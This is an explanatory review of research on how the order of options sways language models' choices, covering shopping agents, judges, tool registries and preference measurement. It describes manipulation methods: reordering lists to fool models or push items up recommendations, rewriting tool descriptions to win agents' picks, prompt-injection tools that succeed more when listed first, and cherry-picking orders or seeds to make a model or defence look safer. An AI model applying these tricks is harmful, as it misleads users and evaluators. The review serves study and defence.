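The result doesn't carry over to other choices, even for the same model. GPT-4o showed no clear preference for any part of the song list, but it almost always chose the first of two identical products. The song titles differed and each agent had its own tastes, so there was usually some reason to prefer one title to another. Lin and colleagues' tests with 160 options also showed that models aren't always consistent with long lists.

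Hashemi and colleagues were mainly interested in a different order, the one in which the agents act. In two further versions of the test, each agent saw how many earlier agents had recommended each song. One version kept the titles in random order, and the other put the most recommended songs first. The researchers ran each version eight times per model, resetting the counts to zero each time, and different songs became popular in different runs.

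They then compared how well a song's later popularity was predicted by its share of recommendations from the first 30 agents and by its appeal to agents who saw no counts. Early recommendations were the better predictor for 12 of the 13 models (all but GPT-5) when the order was random, and for all 13 when popular songs came first.

In Music Lab, when songs were not sorted by downloads, their later popularity had a correlation of only 0.316 with the choices of the first 30 people, compared with 0.740 with the songs' appeal when no counts were shown. When the most downloaded songs came first, the correlations were 0.723 and 0.557. People therefore seem to have followed the crowd mainly when popular songs were also easier to find, although the unsorted version also showed the songs in a grid instead of a list. Most of the models followed the counts wherever the songs appeared. The outcome of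 a market made up of such agents can depend heavily on which of them choose first, even if no agent favours any place in the list.

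## How can someone who controls the order steer the outcome?

In most of the experiments so far, researchers shuffled or swapped the options so that nobody gained from the order. In practice, someone usually sets the order and may care which option wins. That person can often decide which of several close options the model picks, but can rarely make it pick one it rates as clearly worse.

### Who sets the order

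| Who | What they can change | What they can't change |
|---|---|---|
| Shop or search platform | The order of all the listings, and which ones appear | The quality of the products |
| Seller answering an agent's request | How soon its own offer arrives | When rivals answer, or what they offer |
| Owner of a tool registry | The order and format of the listings | What the tools can do |
| Person arranging a comparison | Which options meet, in what order, and which result to report | The options themselves |

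A seller on an ordinary shop page has little direct control over order. *SCI-Defense* (2026), which studies attempts to manipulate product rankings, assumes that a seller can rewrite its own listing but can't change other listings, the customer's request or the ranking model. The platform sees all the listings before the model ranks them, and it can demote any listing.

Similarly, companies that offer tools to agents can strongly influence which tools the agents choose through wording. *ToolTweak* (2025) reports that repeatedly rewriting a tool's name and description raised its share of an agent's choices from about 20% to as much as 81%. Wording can also outweigh a poor position in the list. In an exploratory test with five tools, *Advertising to Agents* found that three models picked the tool with the most sales language every time, wherever it appeared.

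### Close competitors and clear winners

In Yin and colleagues' toy example, the option listed first gets a bonus of 0.2, so listing option a first can't make it win if its rival's merit is more than 0.2 higher. If merit gaps are spread evenly from −1 to 1, an ally who controls the order can raise a's share of wins from 50% to 60%, and an opponent can cut it to 40%.

When a model's choices involve chance, the limit on steering is gradual, and an unlikely option gains only a little from going first. Suppose first place triples an option's odds, meaning its chance of winning divided by its chance of losing. An option that would otherwise win 50% of the time then wins 75% of the time, while one that would otherwise win 1% of the time wins 2.9%.

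In *JEV versus LLMs*, Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026) had Jev, a commercial decision model that returns a probability for each option, compare pairs of survey answers in both orders. Swapping the order changed 36.6% of Jev's least confident choices and none of its most confident ones.

Tool registries show the same limit. In *Advertising to Agents*, being listed first gave a tool a 72-point advantage with GPT-5.4-nano when the listings were identical. The advantage fell to 47 points when the listings differed but were equivalent, and to zero when one of the tools didn't cover the region or language in the request.

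But the effect of order depends on the model's estimate of the merit gap, which can be wrong. In other trials, one tool had a description that praised it but a numerical limit too low for the task, such as three recipients for an email to 120 people. The published averages imply that nano picked the tool that worked about 14% of the time when that tool came first and 85% when it came second. Order therefore decided many choices between a tool that worked and one that didn't. The favoured position had also switched from first to second, so a registry owner who put a tool first to help it would have made it less likely to be picked.

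### Early attacks on exam questions

In *Fool Your (Vision and) Language Model with Embarrassingly Simple Permutations*, Zong, Yu and colleagues (2023) reordered the options in each multiple-choice question until the model gave a wrong answer, and counted a question as correct only if the model got it right in every order. On MMLU, GPT-3.5-turbo's score fell from 64.8% to 40.4%, and Llama-2-70B's from 64.7% to 33.2%. On a set of questions with two options, and so only two possible orders, Llama-2-7B's score fell from 61.8% to 8.2%.

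Many of the scores fell below random guessing, but that comparison is misleading because a model that always answers A gets about 25% of four-option questions right in any one order and none under this attack.

The attack lowered accuracy more than moving every correct answer to the same bad position did. Zong and colleagues infer that the arrangement of the wrong answers matters too. But part of the difference must arise because the attack can put the correct answer in a different position for each question.

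These results mostly no longer apply. When Ok and colleagues tested GPT-6.1 Sol on MMLU, order had no visible effect, although they tried only four of the 24 possible orders.

### Moving an item up a list of recommendations

A recommendation service has a more obvious attacker than an exam does. In *Ranked by Position*, Zhang, Cheng and Chen (2026) gave language models a user's history and 25 candidate items to rank. The researchers picked an item that the user had shown no sign of liking, and the attacker tried to get it into the top five. The attacker could change only the order of the list, but could try up to 50 orders and keep the best.

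With films, this moved 12% of the chosen items from an average rank outside the top five into it. Larger models were not reliably harder to steer. Across Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the share moved into the top five ranged from 10% to 14% for films, 23% to 39% for fashion and 43% to 57% for books. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models had less useful information about the books and clothes, so position had more influence. That fits the limit described above, but they show only an association.

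Five differently worded instructions to ignore the order made no difference to the model. A favourable position improved an item's rank by 1.86 places on average, while adding the user's favourite genre to its description improved it by only 0.33.

Much of the attacker's success came from trying many orders. With one random order instead of 50, only 2.3% of the chosen films moved into the top five. The attacker also needs access to a service that accepts a list in any order and returns the ranking, which an ordinary seller doesn't have. The figures don't measure how often the attack produced a bad recommendation, because an item that a user never rated may still suit them.

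### Choosing the order of a test

Someone who compares AI systems can change the result through details that few readers would think to check. In *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, Bounite and Iklassov (2026) reran a benchmark that measures how often agents fall for malicious tools. In each of 400 cases, the agent has two legitimate tools and one attacker's tool, whose description contains a planted instruction.

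Attacks on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded in 193 cases when the tools were listed in alphabetical order and in 118 when that order was reversed. In the benchmark, every attacker's tool had a name starting with a capital letter, and every legitimate tool had a name in lower case. The sorting program puts capitals first, so alphabetical order always put the attacker's tool at the top. If a registry sorted tools by name, providers could move their own tools up the list in the same way, since they choose the names.

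The change raised the attack success rate by between 6.5 and 18.8 points for three of the seven agents, and moved it by at most 2.5 points for the other four. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B were 0.4 points apart in reverse order, but Llama looked 12.6 points more vulnerable in alphabetical order. A company could therefore make Llama look about as safe as Mistral-Nemo by choosing reverse order.

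By default, the benchmark's tool order depends on a random seed. A defence that repeats the user's task after every tool result lowered the attack success rate on Llama-3.1-8B by 4.5 points with one seed and 1.8 points with another. The defence's developer could run both seeds and publish the better figure.

### Drawing the bracket

A program can also choose among many options by knockout, as Lin and colleagues did with long lists. Suppose a judge model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The judge compares two of them first, then compares the winner with the third.

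| First match | Winner | Final | Overall winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| B against C | B | A against B | A |
| C against A | C | B against C | B |
| A against B | A | C against A | C |

The option that sits out the first match always wins, so whoever draws the bracket picks the winner. They need to know the judge's preferences beforehand, which they can learn by running the three comparisons themselves.

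An organiser who also decides which option the judge sees first can steer the outcome without a cycle. Suppose being listed first is again worth 0.2, and four options are worth 5, 5.05, 5.1 and 5.15. The organiser can make any of them win by listing it first in all its matches. If a fifth option is worth 5.5, it wins whatever the organiser does.

Cycles have a similar limit. An option that beats every other one wins any bracket, and an option that loses to every other one can't win at all. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, use a formula from the 1940s to count the three-way cycles among n options from the number of wins alone, where option i has sᵢ wins:

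n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − the sum of sᵢ(sᵢ − 1)/2 over all options.

With four options that have three, one, one and one wins, this gives 4 − 3 = 1 cycle. The cycle is among the three weaker options, so the bracket can't change the winner.

### Do judge models produce cycles?

AI judges sometimes produce cycles, preferring answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, though good judges do so much less often than weak ones. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) had two older models compare answers from three AI systems in pairs, and averaged the verdicts over both orders of each pair. GPT-4-Turbo produced a cycle on 4.0% of instructions when the three systems differed clearly in quality and on 8.5% when they were similar. GPT-3.5-Turbo did so on 21% to 23%, whichever systems it compared. Deciding every comparison by coin toss would produce cycles 25% of the time.

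GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts on 20 systems, averaged over all the instructions, contained no cycles, so no bracket could have changed the overall winner. But an organiser could still influence rankings that compare every system with a single baseline, because changing the baseline changed the ranking.

Jev also produced few cycles. When Denney and DiGiuseppe had it compare every pair among 80 survey answers, 0.8% of the possible groups of three (639 of 82,160) formed a cycle.

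Position bias causes some cycles but not all. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven open-weight models to compare jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. In a dilemma about whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS-20B chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. The models' choices remained inconsistent even when the researchers analysed each prompt and order separately. Their statistical test also counts inconsistencies milder than a full cycle, so it doesn't show how often an organiser could exploit a cycle.

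Pokharel and colleagues found cycles in higher-stakes decisions when they had three small models compare pairs of people who needed housing and pairs of emergency department patients. If a model confused only close cases, the share of three-way groups that form a cycle should shrink as more people join the list, but it stayed roughly constant. A person's place in the queue can then depend on how the program breaks the cycles. The researchers showed the two people in each comparison in a random order, so position bias may account for some of these cycles.

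### Listing the same thing twice

Suppose five companies each list one equally good tool, and an agent picks a listing at random. Each company gets 20% of the work. If one company lists its tool five times under different names, it has five of the nine listings and gets 56%. Shuffling the list has the same weakness when the agent favours first place, because one of the five copies will come first 56% of the time. Picking a company at random instead of a listing would remove the advantage, provided the registry's operator knows who owns each tool.

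Listing a worse option more than once doesn't help it if the program always takes the highest score, but it can if the choice involves some chance. In a conditional logit, the statistical model that Allouah and colleagues fitted to agents' purchases, each listing gets its own share of sales. A product that wins 10% of sales against a single rival would win 18% if its seller listed it twice. That figure is calculated from the formula, not measured, and a language model that recognised the copies might treat them as one product.

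### When platforms and sellers both exploit the agent

A platform controls the order of its listings and sellers control the wording, so each can profit from a different bias in a shopping agent. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulates a market in which the platform and sellers learn to exploit these biases by trial and error, without communicating. The platform decides how far its ranking depends on sellers' payments instead of quality, and whether to add badges and decoy products. Six sellers decide how much to pay and how heavily to slant their descriptions.

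The table shows the customer's average gain, which is the quality of the product bought minus its price.

| Who adapts | Customer's gain | Change |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nobody, and the platform ranks by quality | 0.303 | |
| Sellers only | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Platform only | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Both | 0.191 | −37.1% |

The two separate effects add up to a loss of 17.4%, but customers lose a further 19.7 points when the two are combined. Sellers' slanted descriptions helped customers when the platform ranked by quality, because the better sellers earned more per sale and could spend more on their descriptions. In a test with fixed rankings, the descriptions did harm only when the ranking depended entirely on payments.

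The position effects in this simulation are assumptions. The shopping agent is a formula, not a language model, and Affonso set its biases to match published measurements, including those from Allouah and colleagues' mock shop. The simulation can show what might follow from such biases, but it isn't evidence that they exist or of how large they are.

With the chosen values, quality and price also have little effect on what the agent buys. It scores each product as 0.15 times its quality minus 0.30 times its price, plus the biases, which include 1.30 for first place. Affonso says quality and price can change the score by about 0.15, but they change it by only about 0.05 across the products listed in the paper. With all the biases set to zero, the agent would choose almost at random and give customers a gain of about 0.14, lower than any figure in the table. Customers did well in the first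 row because the agent followed an honest ranking, and most of the later loss came from the platform abandoning that ranking. When Affonso tripled the weight on quality and made the biases equal, the extra loss from the combination fell from 19.7 points to 10.6.

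## Can a model's preferences be measured if its choices depend on order?

Some researchers ask a language model to make thousands of choices between two outcomes to work out what it values, such as whether it would rank its own survival above a person's. If the order of the options decides some of those choices, part of the result reflects how the researchers laid out the questions. Asking every question in both orders removes much of this problem, but it can't show whether a model that chooses by position is indifferent between the two outcomes, slightly prefers one or can't compare them.

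### From choices to utilities

For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time, asked which the model would prefer, and told it to answer with only "A" or "B". They presented the two outcomes in both orders and usually ran each prompt ten times at temperature one.

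They then looked for a utility function, which gives each outcome a number so that preferred outcomes have higher numbers. In their version, an outcome's utility varies randomly around an average μ with variance σ². The chance that a model chooses outcome x over outcome y is

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the averages are 1.5 and 1.0 and both variances are 0.5, the model chooses x 69% of the time. If the averages are 2 apart, it chooses x 98% of the time.

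Mazeika and colleagues tested the fitted utilities on comparisons they had left out of the fit. The utilities predicted larger models' choices more accurately than smaller models' choices. Larger models also produced fewer cycles, and for the largest, the probability that a group of three outcomes formed a cycle was below 1%. The researchers conclude that coherent values emerge as models grow. Some of the values they inferred are disturbing. They estimate, for example, that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

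Order can't explain most of this pattern. If a model always picked the first option, averaging the two orders would give 50% for every pair, and no set of utilities could predict its choices in new pairs better than chance. A fit also combines evidence from many comparisons, so even if order decides between two outcomes, the fit can rank them by how each does against others.

Fitted utilities can predict a model's choices with high accuracy even if order decides some of them. Suppose order or chance decides 10% of the choices, and the utilities predict all the others correctly. They will also predict about half of that 10% correctly, for a total accuracy of about 95%.

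### Four ways to score 50%

The table shows how often four different choosers pick outcome x over outcome y.

| Chooser | x listed first | x listed second | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Indifferent, picks at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Indifferent, always picks the first | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Slightly prefers x, but position outweighs it | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Can't compare them, so picks the first | 100% | 0% | 50% |

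Looking at the two orders separately identifies the chooser that picks at random, but not the other three.

Mazeika and colleagues argue that a model forced to choose between two options expresses indifference by always answering "A", even when the options are swapped. GPT-4o tended to answer "A" on pairs where it had no clear preference, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". When they averaged the two orders, which turns such answers into 50–50 splits, the fitted utilities predicted held-out choices much better. They call this strong evidence for their interpretation.

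The better fit after averaging across orders is strong evidence that order effects carry little information about the outcomes, but it doesn't show that indifference causes those effects. The formula above has no term for position, so any effect of position makes the fit worse, and averaging would improve it for all three choosers that always pick the first option.

Chen and Xiao's experiment with nearly identical CVs is better evidence of indifference. Most of their models declared a tie when that was an option and otherwise picked the first candidate. But Yin and colleagues' temperature test showed slight preferences in some pairs where the model had seemed to choose purely by position.

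Ten answers in each order would rarely reveal such a weak preference. Treating it as indifference makes a ranking of 500 outcomes only slightly less accurate. The error is larger if position hides a preference that would otherwise be strong, although comparisons with other outcomes may still reveal it.

### Indifferent, or unable to compare?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes a case from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which someone could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would have to be better than the musical one, but that also seems wrong. So apparently neither career is better, and they aren't equally good either. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument.

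*Take the sugar* (Hare, 2010) describes the same pattern in preferences. A person has no preference between A and B. They prefer A+, a slightly better version of A, to A, and they prefer B+ to B. Yet they have no preference between A+ and B, or between B+ and A. Someone who was indifferent between A and B would prefer A+ to B and B+ to A.

This suggests a test for a language model that chooses between A and B by position. A researcher can improve one option slightly and check whether the model then chooses it in both orders. But a position bonus can also make a model ignore a small improvement, so the result needs careful interpretation.

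In Yin and colleagues' toy example, A is worth 5, B is worth 5.1, and the option listed first gets a bonus of 0.2, which is enough to make it win in either order. Each option's value then increases by 0.25.

1. A+ is worth 5.25, so it beats A in both orders. B+ is worth 5.35 and beats B in both orders. The model therefore notices the improvements.
2. A+ leads B by only 0.15, so order still decides between them.
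3. B+ leads A by 0.35, so it wins in both orders.

With a fixed bonus, whichever of A and B was worth at least as much as the other will win in both orders once it is improved. If order still decides the choice no matter which option is improved, as in Hare's pattern, a single scale of value with a fixed bonus can't explain the model's choices.

Incomparability could explain them, but so could a position bonus that varies from pair to pair. The shopping experiments suggested that position may matter more when options differ in many ways. A+ differs from A in one way but may differ from B in many.

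Mazeika and colleagues give an example that comes close to this test. When choosing between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders. It chose the money in both orders when they raised the sum to $10,000, and the car when they lowered it to $1,000. They take this as a sign of indifference at $3,000. But more than tripling the money is a large improvement, which can settle a choice even between options that were hard to compare. A closer test would use a small improvement, such as $3,100. If GPT-4o preferred $3,100 to $3,000 and was exactly indifferent between $3,000 and the car, it should choose $3,100 over the car.

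Philosophers disagree about what the small-improvement argument proves. *The small improvement argument* (2008) objects that the argument can't distinguish incomparability from vagueness in the meaning of "better than". Ruth Chang argues that the two careers are comparable because they are "on a par", which is a fourth relation. On any of these views, giving each career one exact number would make the comparison look more precise than it is.

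### Ladders of improved outcomes

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values*, tested a related requirement, that a model which prefers A to B should also prefer a better version of A to B. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each. Each outcome and its six versions formed a seven-step ladder, and they kept 100 of the 146 ladders after checking them with GPT-5.5.

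Each model then compared every version with 30 fixed outcomes, ten times in each order at temperature zero. This gave 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often each of the seven versions beat one fixed outcome. A curve passed if the share of wins never fell as the versions improved. The table shows the share of curves that passed for the six models tested both with and without reasoning.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
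|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |

Reasoning helped five of the six models, especially the smallest GPT-5.4 model, but made GLM-4.5-Hybrid worse. Size predicted performance poorly, since GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 in both settings. Ajayi and colleagues therefore dispute the claim that coherence grows with scale, though they acknowledge that the smaller models may have learned from larger ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

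When these six models compared two versions from the same ladder directly, they picked the better one at least 94% of the time, so failing to recognize the better version doesn't explain the failures. A model could choose the fifth version over the fourth and still choose the fourth more often than the fifth when each was compared with some other outcome.

The test is very strict, however, because a curve fails if any one of its six steps dips. If each step had an independent 5% chance of dipping, only about 74% of curves would pass, roughly GPT-5.4 Mini's score with reasoning. One changed answer out of 20 can cause a dip, and rounding on a busy server can change an answer even at temperature zero. Across the 16 set-ups tested, a curve that moves in only one direction accounted for 93% of the variation in win rates on average, so most of the reversals were probably small.

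A model could also pass the test while ignoring the outcomes. If it always picked the first option, it would choose each outcome 50% of the time at every step, so its curves would never fall and it would score 100%. A model that can't compare the two outcomes and falls back on position would pass in the same way. The test therefore detects contradictions but not the missing preferences that Hare describes.

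A flat curve can also come from a strong preference that no step on the ladder overturns. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score in the table and a notably flat average curve. Ajayi and colleagues report that win rates were mostly near 0 or 1, so strong preferences are a more likely explanation than position here.

The researchers found the most reversals on ladders about personal freedom and religion, and suggest that the models reproduce disagreements in their training text. These two categories contain only four of the 100 ladders, so the pattern could easily be chance.

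### When "it depends" is an allowed answer

A forced choice requires the model to favour one outcome, so it can't directly show that the model has no preference. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in the abstract, and let them answer that the two were equal or that it depended. Between 48.2% and 100% of each model's answers were neutral in this way. A forced choice would have produced an "A" or a "B" in each of these comparisons, and the order of the options could have decided which.

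Mahajan and colleagues compared a model's stated preferences, which are its answers to abstract questions, with its revealed preferences, which are the values it favours when it chooses what to do in a concrete dilemma. Under forced choice, Llama-3.1-405B's stated and revealed rankings of 16 values had a correlation of only about 0.2. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when the model could give neutral answers to the abstract questions and the researchers left those answers out of the ranking. This suggests that many of the forced answers had been noise.

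Allowing neutral answers in the dilemmas too brought the correlation close to zero or made it negative for many models. Some models gave so few definite answers that the researchers could hardly rank their values. Mistral's 8-billion-parameter models gave neutral answers in nearly every dilemma, while the Llama models still mostly chose an option.

A model that gives a neutral answer may not be indifferent. Someone with firm views about particular cases could still sensibly say "it depends" when asked whether truthfulness matters more than privacy.

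The opposite error also occurs. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave two models a description of someone's preferences that left certain options incomparable. The correct answer for those options was "can't decide", but the models almost never gave it, even though they correctly answered every matching question that had a definite answer. The test used someone else's preferences, so it didn't measure the models' own, but it shows that a model may pick an option even when it could decline and has no basis for choosing.

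Surveys of models' cultural values face the same difficulty. Researchers give a model questions designed for people and compare its answers with those of different populations. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell challenged this practice in their 2025 paper *Randomness, not representation*. Mahajan and colleagues cite it as evidence that forced answers are highly sensitive to framing and task constraints.

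Suppose a survey has ten questions, each with one answer that puts the family first and one that puts the individual first. Whatever the order, a model chooses the family on three questions and the individual on three. On the other four, it picks whichever answer is listed first. It therefore gives seven family answers if those are listed first and three if they are listed second, so it could resemble two very different countries. Averaging over both orders would give five family answers, which makes the model look moderate although it had no settled answer to four of the questions.

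### One ranking or several

Averaging also assumes that a model has a single ranking to recover. Chawla and colleagues suggest that some models behave as if they switched between several. Each ranking can be consistent even if the combined choices are not. Suppose a model follows one of three rankings at random, each a third of the time:

- A, then B, then C
- B, then C, then A
- C, then A, then B

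A beats B in two of the three rankings, B beats C in two, and C beats A in two. The combined choices form a cycle, although no single ranking contains one. Condorcet described this paradox for voters in the eighteenth century.

The statistical model draws a ranking and then chooses using the scores in that ranking, with some chance of picking at random instead. If the data combine both orders, this method also makes an AI model that always picks the first option look random. The table shows the effective number of rankings for some AI models. A value of 1 means one ranking carries all the weight, and the number rises as the weight spreads over more rankings.

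| Model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49 | 4.86 |

The method gave a value of 2.57 for people's answers to the moral dilemmas. That value combines many people's answers, while each of the other values describes one model.

Chawla and colleagues compare the rankings to a parliament of perspectives learned from many writers, but some of the rankings may reflect patterns of error rather than values. It took nearly five rankings to describe OLMo 3 7B's answers about which of two cities has more people, and conflicting values are an unlikely cause of that result. The method also became less reliable in tests with five rankings, and the researchers claim only that models behave as if they had several rankings.

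If a model switches between rankings, a 50% score could also mean that it strongly prefers x half the time and strongly prefers y the other half. A user who asks once would get a firm answer either way.

The form of a question can also cause inconsistency, which showing every pair in both orders would not correct. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models a description of a traveller's or tenant's preferences and asked about prices in two ways. If a model estimates that someone would pay $300 for one flight and $250 for another, it should also estimate that they would prefer the first until it cost $50 more than the second. The answers to the two kinds of question persistently disagreed, and no single set of dollar values could reproduce them all.

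### Preferred outcomes as incentives

A utility function that predicts a model's forced choices well may still predict little of what the model does elsewhere. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted seven models' utilities for policies and for the number of lives saved in different countries, religions and animal species. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average.

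They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. The prompt said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. For each task, one version of the prompt named an outcome from the top third of the model's ranking, and another named one from the bottom third. Three judge models, which couldn't see the promised outcome, compared the two entries in both orders.

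| Comparison | How often the first-named version won |
|---|---:|
| Preferred outcome against less preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Added instruction to make a strong effort against none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The preferred outcomes made no detectable difference. The 95% confidence interval was 48.7% to 53.6%, and no model improved reliably on any task. The other comparisons show that the models could write better and that the judges could detect the improvement. The models also responded to what the sponsor would fund, at least when the sponsor would fund something harmful.

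This is good evidence that the fitted preferences don't motivate models to write better. The preferences could still be meaningful, because a model might write equally well for any acceptable cause and still favour one when asked to choose. Mazeika and colleagues found that fitted preferences partly carried over to open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. These questions had no "A" or "B" to choose from, and the largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

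## How should order dependence be tested, and how should ties be broken?

A good test of order dependence separates the effect of order from random variation, and measures how many individual decisions change as well as the average bias toward a position. Someone still has to choose a tie-break rule for the decisions that change, or accept whatever the code happens to do.

### Repeat, swap, compare

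The basic test for pairs has three steps:

1. Run every comparison twice in the same order and count how many verdicts change. This measures noise.
2. Run every comparison with the options swapped and calculate the flip rate.
3. Compare the two. Only a flip rate above the noise is evidence that order matters.

Suppose a judge model compares 100 pairs of essays, seeing each pair in both orders, and repeating a comparison in the same order always gives the same verdict. The model picks the same essay in both orders for 60 pairs, whichever essay comes first for 30 pairs, and whichever comes second for 10. The verdict depends on order in 40 of the 100 pairs, so the flip rate is 40%. Of the 200 verdicts, 120 go to the essay shown first (60 from the 60 stable pairs and 60 from the 30 pairs where the model always picks the first essay), so the first-shown pick rate is 60%.

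If 20 of the 40 unstable pairs instead go to the first essay and 20 to the second, the pick rate is 50% and the flip rate is still 40%.

Real judges show both patterns. *Prompt Template Positional Bias Testing*, part of the documentation for pairwiseLLM, a software package for comparing pieces of writing, reports swap tests on 190 pairs of short texts. The table, calculated from the published percentages for one of its prompts, shows how the flips divided.

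| Model | Pairs that flipped | First text both times | Second text both times |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22 | 14 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 22 | 0 | 22 |
| GPT-5.1, with reasoning | 27 | 0 | 27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31 | 30 | 1 |

The two Claude models, both tested without reasoning, had the same flip rate, but only Opus leaned clearly towards one position. The prompt included an instruction not to default to the first text, which may have pushed some models towards the second.

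pairwiseLLM checks for a lean with a binomial test on all 380 verdicts, which gives Opus a p-value of 0.027. This understates the evidence, because every stable pair contributes one verdict for each position whatever the model's lean. If the tester counts only the flips, all 22 went the same way, which would happen less than once in a million times by chance if the pairs were independent.

The package doesn't repeat comparisons in the same order, so its flip rates include noise. Ideally, a tester repeats both orders, since a model can be noisier in one than in the other. Suppose a model picks essay A 90% of the time when A comes first and 60% of the time when A comes second. Two runs with A first disagree 18% of the time, two runs with A second disagree 48% of the time, and one run in each order disagrees 42% of the time. A tester who repeated only the second order would see more disagreement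 within that order than between the two orders, and would wrongly conclude that order had no effect.

The average of the two noise rates is 33%, and the flip rate is 9 points higher. If the runs are independent, this excess equals the square of the difference that order makes, here 0.3² = 0.09, so it is zero only when order makes no difference.

### Tests with more than two options

Two options have only two possible orders, but four have 24 and ten have more than 3.6 million. Testers therefore usually try a selection.

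| Design | Prompts per question, 4 options | Prompts per question, 10 options | What it can miss |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| All permutations | 24 | 3,628,800 | No order effects |
| Cyclic rotations | 4 | 10 | Effects of neighbouring options |
| Balanced Latin square | 4 | 10 | Effects of longer sequences |
| Random shuffles | Any number | Any number | Some positions, by chance |
| One order per question, balanced across the test | 1 | 1 | Flips on individual questions |

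Cyclic rotation moves the first option to the end each time, giving ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. Every option appears once in every position, but B comes straight after A in three of the four orders. If A is poor and makes the next option look good, B benefits in all three.

A balanced Latin square avoids this. In the orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB, every option appears once in every position and comes straight after every other option exactly once. With an odd number of options, a balanced design usually needs twice as many orders as there are options.

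Random shuffles can produce any arrangement, but a few shuffles may never put some options in some positions. With four options, a given option has a 32% chance of never coming first in four shuffles and a 6% chance in ten. The choice between rotations and shuffles may not matter much in practice. When Blankenstein and colleagues tried both on GPT-3.5, no tool's share of calls differed by more than about ten percentage points between the two methods, and some of that difference was probably noise.

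The design that needs the fewest queries shows each question once and balances positions over the whole test. Rahman and Salam (2026) used it in *CCD-Bench* for 2,182 dilemmas, each with ten answers reflecting the values of different world regions. They arranged the answers in Latin squares, so each region's answers appeared almost equally often in every position. This keeps a simple position bias from producing their main finding, that all 17 models chose the Nordic answer most often.

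It gives much weaker support for the claim that ordering effects are negligible. Each model saw each dilemma in only one order, so the test couldn't detect whether reordering the options would change a model's choice. The measurement of position bias also combined all 17 models, which could hide opposite biases in different models. Even so, some bias towards the first position remained. When models chose an Eastern European answer, it was in first place 15.5% of the time, compared with 10% expected by chance.

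Flip rates from different test designs aren't directly comparable. Suppose a model ignores order but departs from its usual answer 5% of the time. Its answers will vary on about 10% of questions if each is asked twice, and on about 40% if each is asked ten times. A tester who uses ten orders therefore also needs to run ten repeats in a fixed order for comparison.

### Corrections that work only on average

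The simplest correction is to run both orders and count a flip as a tie. In the example with 100 pairs, this gives 60 decisions and 40 ties. Averaging gives each option half a point for a flip, which is equivalent if there is one verdict per order. With probabilities or many runs, averaging keeps more information. An option that wins 95% of the time when it comes first and 15% when it comes second averages 55%, and counting that flip as a tie would discard its slight lead.

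Showing each pair once, in a random order, also removes the average advantage of a position and needs no extra comparisons. But each close decision then depends on which order came up.

For tests with an answer key, Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025), in *SCOPE*, estimate a model's position prior, which is how often it picks each position when given no question. They do this by asking the model thousands of times to choose among random letters. They then place the correct answer in position i with probability proportional to 1/pᵢ, where pᵢ is the model's probability of picking that position, so correct answers appear more often in positions the model rarely picks.

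Jeong and colleagues prove that, under their method, a model guessing by position alone will be right at most 1/n of the time on questions with n options. But by the same formula, placing the correct answer at random already gives exactly 1/n. Their method goes further and penalises biased models, so a model that picks the four positions 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time would guess correctly 19.2% of the time, compared with 25% for an unbiased model. The method also assumes that a bias measured on meaningless prompts carries over to real questions, which is doubtful because some models favoured different positions for good and poor CVs.

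In their test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 500 questions, the number it answered identically in all five runs rose from 371 to 457. The number it got right in at least three of the five runs barely changed, from 419 to 417. All five runs of a question used the same order, so the test shows that the answers became more repeatable but doesn't show that order mattered less.

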